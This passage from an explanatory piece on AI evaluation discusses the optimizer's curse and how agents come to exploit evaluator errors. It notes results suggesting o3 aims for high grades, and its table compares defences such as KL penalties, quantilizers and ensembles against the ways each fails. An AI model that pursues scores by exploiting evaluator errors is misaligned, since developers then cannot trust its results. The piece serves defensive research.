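This reply works for a planner that aims for good results and uses scores as evidence. If its goal is the score itself, a plan that scores well because of the evaluator's error is a success, and understanding the optimizer's curse gives the planner no reason to reject it. Even a planner with the right goal may not be able to tell which scores are wrong. If it has established that none of the 100 plans is actually worth more than 6, it can reject the one that scores 8, but this check would miss a worthless plan that scored 6. The planner would then have to shrink its scores, limit its search or gather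 more evidence, as a human decision-maker would.

Turner's argument is a good reason not to make high grades an agent's explicit goal. Training an agent to pursue the intended result is harder. Grades in training may produce the goal Turner wants to avoid, as Højmark and colleagues' results for o3 suggest. Reinforcement learning also reinforces overrated answers whether or not the agent aims for them, so developers would still need the other defences during training.

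### The defences compared

| Defence | Error it addresses | What it needs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty or early stopping | Overrated outputs far from the starting policy | A penalty strength or stopping point, chosen with trusted checks | Errors are heavy-tailed or lie close to the starting policy |
| Quantilizer | Rare but severe errors | A trusted distribution and a choice of q | Harm is too common in that distribution, or q is too small |
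| Uncertainty penalty | Errors where the evaluator is unsure | Reliable estimates of uncertainty | The evaluator is confidently wrong |
| Inference-time pessimism | Overrated answers that are rare under the original model | Good average accuracy and a well-chosen setting | The evaluator is poor on ordinary answers |
| Ensemble | Errors that evaluators do not share | Several evaluators with different weaknesses | All of them overrate the same answer |
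| Retraining on checked outputs | Errors that the optimizer has begun to exploit | Trusted labels throughout training | Labels are wrong, or the evaluator is too simple to learn from them |
| Adversarial repair of rubrics | Missing or vague criteria | A strong attacker and a reliable judge of quality | The judge misses the flaw, or training finds a new exploit |
| Backtracking | Errors in scoring unfinished answers | An exact final verdict and much more computation | The final checker accepts wrong answers |
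| An agent that does not aim for high grades | Deliberate search for the evaluator's errors | A way to train the intended goal | Training produces an agent that wants high grades anyway |
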